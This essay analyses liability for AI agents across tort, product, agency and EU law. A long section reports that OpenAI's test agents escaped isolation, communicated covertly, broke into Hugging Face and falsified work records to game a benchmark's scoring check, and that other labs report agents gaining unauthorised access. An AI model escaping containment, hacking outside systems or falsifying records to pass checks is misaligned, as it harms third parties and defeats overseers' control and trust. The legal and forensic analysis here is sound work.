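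The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, needs targeted changes, not a complete overhaul. He compares causation in AI cases to causation in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

In some medical malpractice cases, courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, and the same method could work for agents. Suppose a provider carelessly leaves out an approval feature, and tests show that the feature would have prevented 40% of one kind of failure. The usual rule requires each victim to prove that the feature would probably have prevented her loss. No victim can prove this, so the provider pays nothing, even though its carelessness caused about 40% of the losses. If courts instead awarded each victim 40% of her loss, the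 provider would pay for roughly the harm it caused. But courts have mostly confined this approach to medicine, and applying it to agents would require good test data on how often each safeguard works.

### Product liability

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. She must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. It's not always clear whether software counts as a product, what makes an agent defective, or which losses the law covers.

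US law treats manufacturing defects and design defects differently. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. A model with poor training data does not clearly fit either category, since every copy has the same flaw but nobody intended it. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it.

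Singapore's product liability rules cover only narrow cases, such as consumer goods that do not meet set safety standards, and do not extend to losses from AI. The European Union is going much further. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that EU consumers have had a right to compensation for defective products since 1985 and that the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and AI systems and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

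The directive makes several things easier for claimants:

- Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model developer may have to pay for a flaw in an agent that another company built.
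- Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The rule on components matters because *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) places the most serious gaps in liability for agents among model developers.

In most cases, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If an agent tries to break into other systems once in 100,000 tasks on average, there is about a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 300,000 realistic test runs. The defect is therefore discoverable in principle, although few companies would run that many tests. Courts will have to decide whether being discoverable in principle is enough to defeat the defence.

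The directive's main limit is the kinds of loss it covers. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. People cannot claim for pure financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. Someone whose agent deleted her family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive after its agent deleted a business database, and Geoffrey Fowler could not have claimed for the $31 spent on eggs. The people in Alice's case who lost money after their documents leaked would have to rely on other law, such as data protection rules.

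### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, known as the principal. A shop that lets its buyer order stock has to pay for what the buyer orders. If the buyer exceeds a spending limit that the supplier didn't know about, the shop may still have to pay, because the supplier had good reason to believe the buyer had authority. To hold a principal liable, a claimant generally has to show that the agent had authority or reasonably appeared to have it.

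AI agents do not fit these rules neatly, because they are not legal persons and cannot be anyone's agent in this sense. Courts can instead treat them as tools, so that the software's actions count as the user's. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can already form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. This approach works well when an AI agent follows its instructions, but when it departs from them, there may be no human decision behind the act for a court to attribute to anyone.

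IMDA's group discussed agency law only briefly and chose to focus on contract and negligence. Two North American cases show how courts have treated companies that act through software.

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give such reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

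A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

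*Moffatt* is a modest precedent, although it is often cited as proof that companies are liable for their AI. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information. Moffatt was also a customer, so the tribunal readily found a duty of care. The case shows that a company cannot treat its software as a separate legal entity, but it does not help someone with no relationship to the company prove negligence.

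#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and they all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. Workday argued that the employers had made the decisions and that anti-discrimination law did not apply to a software supplier.

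In July 2024 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed. US anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be one if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. The agent here is the company, a legal person, not its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

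The 2024 ruling matters to system providers because customers increasingly delegate decisions to the providers' agents. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent that rejects job applicants makes decisions for the customer, so its provider may share the customer's legal duties. IMDA's group listed this as an open issue for Singapore.

### Whose knowledge counts when algorithms trade?

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew. In many countries, for example, a buyer cannot hold a seller to an obvious pricing mistake that the buyer noticed before agreeing to the deal. When software makes the deal, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

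Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, which cut off its software from outside market prices. As a result, a trading program belonging to another company, B2C2, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

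The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. He had not known about the mistake, so the trades were binding and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Lord Mance disagreed and thought the court should have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised an obvious error.

Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing in the same situation. It made some sense to ask what the programmer knew, since he had decided in advance how the program would respond. An AI agent, however, can make a deal that no programmer or user considered. Suppose an agent buys a $2,000 laptop that a shop has mistakenly priced at $2. A human buyer would notice the mistake, and the shop could cancel the sale. Under the majority's approach, the agent's owner might keep the laptop because no person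 knew about the mistake.

Lord Mance's test would prevent this but make deals less certain. A price of $2 is plainly wrong, but at $1,400 the laptop might just be on sale, and the parties would not know whether the deal was binding until a court decided. I expect that uncertainty to be tolerable for extreme errors, which matter most.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred the argument that Air Canada tried. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers ordinary users as well as companies. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was more at fault.

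Under California's AB 316, a company whose agent deletes a supplier's files cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the supplier would have lost the files anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the model developer was mostly to blame. The law removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation, so the supplier must prove every element of its claim.

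The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because it bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but not from making the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Yet lawmakers had identified unpredictability as the problem. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts may struggle with foreseeability when autonomous systems behave in unexpected ways. Much will depend on whether courts require defendants to foresee only the type of harm, as in *Hughes*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that a break-in by the company's agents was foreseeable, may provide an early answer.

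No US federal law fully settles how developers, deployers and users should share liability, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The report also says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that AI labs should not have immunity and that holding developers accountable for their products was the best way to ensure safety.

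### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance rather than rules for compensating people afterwards. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that books classes would not.

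Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

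These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Separate duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, explains that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, including with fines.

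Fines go to the authorities, not to victims, but the Act can still help victims who sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. The delay also weakens product liability claims, because claimants will have fewer such requirements to rely on until December 2027.

### Who pays when an agent moves the wrong money?

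Banks have started telling customers that they may have to bear losses caused by AI agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that executives also said customers could be liable if an agent using their login details took an unwanted action. Bank of America has emailed customers a similar warning. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that any such responsibility is subject to consumer protection law.

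A bank has an interest in saying this, and its statements do not determine the law. But a customer could well be left without a remedy. Suppose an American gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a $400 electricity bill, and it sends $4,000 to a stranger.

| Whom she could claim from | Basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank | US rules on unauthorised payments | She gave the agent her login details |
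| Her bank | Contract | The terms may require her to sign in herself |
| The agent's provider | Contract | Its terms may exclude liability |
| The agent's provider | Negligence | She must prove carelessness, and her loss is purely financial |
| The agent's provider | Product liability | It generally does not cover purely financial loss |
| The stranger | Return of a mistaken payment | She must find the stranger, who may have spent the money |

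The US rules on electronic payments usually limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, to as little as $50 if she reports it quickly. But a transfer does not normally count as unauthorised if she gave her login details to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Regulators wrote this exception to cover transfers made by people, so it is uncertain how it applies to an AI agent that ignores its user's instructions. The EU's new product liability directive also excludes pure financial loss, so a consumer in Europe would not have a product liability claim either.

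The problem may already be occurring. EconoTimes cites an Axios report that banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, some of which appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. Restricting agents' access to accounts would prevent many of these disputes. 财联社 reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab plans to let outside AI models read account balances and investment research but not transfer money. An agent with that access could not have sent the $4,000, whatever went wrong with its plan.

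### Should liability depend on fault?

Strict liability has a good argument in its favor, because the bank customer would find it difficult to prove carelessness. It would also give providers a reason to reduce the risks that remain after they have taken reasonable care.

Suppose an agent causes $500,000 of harm once in every 100,000 tasks, or $5 per task on average. A safeguard that costs $1 per task would prevent 60% of this harm, saving $3 per task. A reasonable company would add it, and a court might find a company negligent if it did not. The remaining harm averages $2 per task. Under a negligence rule, other people bear that cost because the company has taken reasonable care. If the company makes $1.50 profit per task, it will want to sell as many as possible. Under strict liability, it would pay the $2 itself and lose 50 cents on each task, so it would have to raise its price, improve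 the agent or restrict it to safer work.

Strict liability also saves courts from deciding what level of care was reasonable, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. But a victim must still prove that the agent caused the loss and, in product liability, that it was defective.

Opponents point out that the law has usually reserved strict liability for products with a clear purpose or for unusually dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, although he had not been careless himself. Some members of IMDA's group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escaping water, but others objected to treating agents as dangerous things. Some members feared open-ended claims because a flaw in a popular model could harm the customers of thousands of companies at once, far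 beyond the local damage a reservoir can cause.

Another complication, according to Herbosch, is that the benefits of AI may go largely to people other than those who would be liable. If a company had to pay for all the harm its agent caused but could charge for only part of the benefit, it might withdraw an agent that did more good than harm. This argument is strongest for uses with wide public benefits, such as medical research, and weaker for an assistant whose users pay for the benefits they receive.

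The group's worry about careless users (moral hazard) hardly applies to strangers, who cannot choose an agent's task or permissions. Herbosch similarly distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle from a patient whose hospital uses AI without her knowledge. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for harm to third parties than for harm to users, and a court could reduce a careless user's compensation instead of refusing it. How much either rule would change companies' behaviour is still theoretical, because nobody has good data on how liability affects the safety of agents.

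#### Caps and presumptions

A cap on liability would make the risk easier to estimate and insure, but it would leave victims with the most uncompensated losses in the largest disasters. If a flaw costs 100,000 people $400 each, the total is $40 million. Under a $10 million cap, each person would recover only $100, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

A court might presume that a provider was careless if it kept no records of what its agent did, unless the provider could show otherwise. Such a presumption would not limit the amount of damages. It would reward companies that test their agents and keep good logs, which strict liability does not do directly. It would not help the victim when a company can prove that it took every reasonable precaution, so lawmakers would still have to decide which of them should bear the loss.

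Presumptions seem the better compromise for most disputes between businesses and their users, because usually only the company has the evidence. When an agent harms strangers, presumptions leave too much of the loss with people who had no part in deciding to use the agent. IMDA's group also suggested quicker and simpler procedures for consumers, which could matter more than the choice of liability rule when the loss is a few hundred dollars.

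### Europe's argument over a separate liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims, alongside new product liability rules, but the EU never adopted it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In most cases, claimants would still have had to prove the fault. But the directive could have helped people claim for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as financial loss or discrimination, where national law allowed such claims.

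The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over the decision in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules, some of which were not yet in force.

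The centre-right is divided, however. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the same political group as Kokalari, was among those who saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

Kokalari and Virkkunen have a reasonable case that Europe should see how its existing rules work before adding more. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and a company can pay a fine under it without compensating anyone. Van Sparrentak's phone charger is not the best example of what is missing, because the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and will soon treat software in much the same way. The clearer gaps are financial losses and harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers the testing and development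 of AI before it is sold. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service, so it probably would not apply if an agent escaped from an internal test and broke into another firm's computers. The affected firm would have to prove negligence or find some other claim under national law.

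## Who was held to account when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI has since faced questions from independent investigators, a legal non-profit, California's attorney general and the European Commission. By early December there were no reports of a court or regulator penalising it, and the most detailed outside account of the attack covered only questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

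### What happened in July

Early that month, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

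OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, which the investigators date to 11 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning text suggests that they expected this software to check how they had reached each answer, and that they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

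OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office.

### One company and an outside victim

OpenAI trained the models, built the agents, chose their tasks and ran them, so it was the model developer, system provider, deployer and operator. In Alice's case, several parties filled those roles. Hugging Face was a third party, like the cloud provider Z.

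This largely removes the problem of many hands. OpenAI cannot blame a deployer for ignoring its warnings or a user for writing a careless prompt. ExploitGym's developers had included the impossible tasks by mistake, but OpenAI chose the benchmark and controlled the conditions in which the agents attempted it.

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody was quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without a human telling it to. In this case, OpenAI is clearly the company that should answer, but it is harder to say whether it should have foreseen the attack, how much care it owed outsiders while testing, and who is entitled to demand an explanation. Some of these questions are harder still because the agents were unreleased, so there were no customers with contracts to enforce and no product on the market for a regulator to inspect.

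The main forums differ in how they can get answers and in what they can do with them.

| Forum | How it can get answers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood investigators | With OpenAI's consent | Public criticism |
| LASST, a legal non-profit | Through court-ordered disclosure, if its suit proceeds | A court order to stop certain conduct |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas and court-ordered disclosure | Court orders, civil penalties and repayment of money |
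| EU AI Office | Formal requests and evaluations of models | Fines and restrictions on access to the EU market |

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records.

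The investigators corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, which The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They also clarified reports that the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Greenblatt (2026) explains in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents did try to falsify records of their work, but usually to fool the scoring software, and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

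OpenAI defined the scope, however, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate, which are the matters a court would most want to know about. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

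A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

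Relying on voluntary cooperation also has a drawback. Five weeks after the investigators published their report, LASST used it as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI. US law bars the use of the transport board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have one less reason to withhold information from the board. An AI developer that invites investigators in has no such protection.

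### Two lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That law mainly lets the owner of a computer system sue, and LASST does not own Hugging Face's systems. It therefore relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break another law.

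To use this route, LASST must show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can be enough, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna. That ruling supports LASST's claim, but LASST still has to prove the facts.

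A bigger difficulty is that the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but barring that argument does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST addresses this by alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

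LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The law already forbids this, but violating a court order could bring faster penalties than breaking the law alone. LASST is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, for unfair competition and public nuisance.

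A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or a clear road. The state can sue over one even if no victim does. Nuisance cases usually concern a continuing problem, so the claim fits pollution better than an attack that lasted about two and a half days. This may be why the California Attorney General's Office emphasizes other incidents. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed foreign government databases containing health information, and that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

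California's unfair competition claim covers OpenAI's public statements as well as its conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. The state could win on this point even if a court found the attack hard to foresee.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking for an end to the nuisance, an order against unfair practices, the return of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents once each against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The alleged deception could lead to far larger penalties if the court counted every person who received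 a misleading assurance, since a million people would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) had found no reports by 17 November of a ruling or of a response from OpenAI in court.

### Should OpenAI have seen it coming?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, yet tested them with safeguards removed, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

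Removing safeguards is not careless in itself, because a tester has to see what a model does without them to learn how dangerous it could be. But this leaves the test environment and the people monitoring it as the main protection for everyone else, so a developer should take more care over both. Unauthorised access is also an obvious type of harm from an agent practising hacking, and under the approach in *Hughes* that may be enough.

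The events of the preceding weeks are more damaging, if the allegations are right. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges in its complaint that the agents first accessed the internet on 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. Greenblatt partly supports this chronology, noting that OpenAI itself described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training from May.

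None of this establishes when OpenAI's staff recognised the danger. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Either could support the argument that OpenAI took too little care, but only ignoring the signs, which implies having noticed them, clearly helps LASST show that the company acted knowingly. The decision to resume on 7 July is probably the most important one to examine, because OpenAI had by then found something serious enough to take a system offline. A court would need to know who approved the restart, what they had been told and what they had changed.

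California says it has struggled to get this kind of information. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The dispute matters whatever the outcome of the main claims, because an investigator without the full list of incidents has to rely on the company's judgement of which ones were serious.

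### Europe's inquiry

The EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

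On 6 December the inquiry was still preliminary. A Commission spokesperson said officials were assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

Under these rules, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Commission gained these powers on 2 August, three weeks after the attack, although the duties they enforce began earlier.

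OpenAI's best defence in Europe may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That seems a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, since an attack does an outside company the same harm whether or not the agent is on sale. But the Act's purpose does not override its exemption, so the companies would have good reason to challenge a fine in court.

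The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over risks to consumers. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in late September to block the company from developing models without independent oversight. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states demanding transparency from OpenAI. The announcement from its Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, imprecisely describes the experimental model as "released", when OpenAI had been testing it internally.

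### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI says California's lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. It says most of the cases it has found were low-severity, with little or no impact. This is compatible with California's figure of more than 80 cases, since losing control of an agent does not always harm anyone.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported that their models staged similar attacks, according to Bot Mutiny, and The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. This is a fair reason for California to look at the other companies, but a weaker answer to the claims against OpenAI, because a whole industry can take too little care, as the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had. It is also harder to call a risk unforeseeable once every laboratory has identified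 it.

Smalley reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had published a technical report, commissioned the independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. It said it had also created a framework for identifying and disclosing further incidents. Publishing this much exposed the company to criticism and gave LASST much of its evidence. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and the investigators' agreement did not allow them to assess the fixes.

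### What Hugging Face could get

Hugging Face has the most obvious right to an explanation and compensation, but it had not sued when LASST did. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for this. A platform that depends on AI developers may be reluctant to sue one of them.

The other proceedings may not help Hugging Face much financially. LASST seeks no damages, and any European fine would go to the authorities. California has asked for the return of lost money, but the Unfair Competition Law generally limits this to money the defendant gained through the unfair practice. OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on investigating the attack and repairing its systems. To recover those costs, Hugging Face would probably have to reach a settlement or bring its own claim.

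## Can anyone establish afterwards what an agent did and which part failed?

California's dispute with OpenAI is partly about records, because the company holds most of the evidence about what its agents did. Good records usually let an investigator reconstruct an agent's actions, but finding the cause of a failure is much harder. On the best-known test, a leading method from October 2026 identifies the step that went wrong in only a third to a half of cases. An agent's own explanation is not reliable enough to establish the cause.

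### What an investigator needs

An investigator needs to know who authorised the task, which versions of the model and scaffold ran, and what permissions the agent had. The record should also contain every tool call with its result, and what any human approver saw and decided.

The scaffold should write this log, not the agent, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their work. A tamper-evident log also exposes later editing by people. For each new entry, the software calculates a short code, or hash, from the entry and the previous hash:

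hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If somebody changes entry 40 in the log, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate all these hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider such as an auditor. The method cannot show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it.

The log also has to identify the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests using such IDs to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, an ID can connect them to the original. But attackers could steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users.

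An agent's ID does not prove that anyone authorised its actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending the protocols that let people sign in to one service through another. The system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when its authority expires. A website can check all three before it deals with the agent.

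### One purchase, from request to ticket

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to book a flight to Tokyo on 3 December for up to $700. In this version of Company Y's product, one agent makes the booking and a second checks it before payment. Alice ends up with a ticket for 12 March.

| Part of the record | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | One flight, one airline, at most $700, valid until midnight, signed by Alice | Alice authorised a purchase within these limits |
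| Agent ID token | Instance number, Company Y, model and scaffold versions | Which system made the booking |
| Tool call | Search for flights on "03/12" | The booking agent put the day first |
| Tool result | Flights on 12 March | The airline's software put the month first |
| Checking agent | Received Alice's request and the chosen flight; replied that they matched | The check took place and missed the error |
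| Payment | $640, accepted by the airline | The price was within Alice's limit |
| Human approval | None requested | Alice did not see the date before the agent paid |

An investigator could establish all this in minutes. The airline has its own log of the sale, so Company Y could not change its version without being detected. The airline can also prove that it checked the agent's authority before taking the money.

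The delegation token did not prevent the mistake, because it limited the price but not the date. South and colleagues think formal permissions work better for controlling resources, such as money and files, than for describing open-ended tasks. They suggest having a model translate a user's plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to approve. However, the model can mistranslate the instructions, and the user may approve the rules without noticing.

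### What the records cost

A full record of Alice's booking would include her travel plans and probably her passport number. The company that verifies her identity could also see which services her agents use, and South and colleagues warn that it could become a single point of surveillance. Digital credentials that reveal only the facts needed for each transaction would reduce this risk, but less ready-made software supports them.

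Storing the records of agent runs is cheap compared with analyzing them. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median size of about one megabyte. At that size, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would add about 11 gigabytes of records daily. In another test, with shorter logs, a thorough search by Claude Opus 4.8 cost an average of $3.43 per run. At that price, examining all 10,000 runs would cost about $34,000 a day, so most companies would have to choose which runs to investigate.

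System providers may also want to keep an agent's standing instructions and design secret, although these help explain failures. A court can order disclosure under confidentiality rules, but a customer investigating a failed booking usually cannot.

The record can also break off when an agent passes work to another company's agent. If Alice's assistant asked another firm's agent to find a hotel, Company Y's log might contain only the messages between them. South and colleagues propose that the second agent restate its permissions precisely, get approval from Alice or the first agent, and then provide a receipt for what it did. Current products are far from this. The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found that only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites. Six of the 30 products identified themselves in ways that resembled a person using Chrome, so they may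 look like ordinary visitors in a website's log.

### Does a complete record reveal the cause?

The record of Alice's booking contains the relevant facts, but people could still disagree about which agent failed, because the booking agent wrote an ambiguous date and the checking agent missed it.

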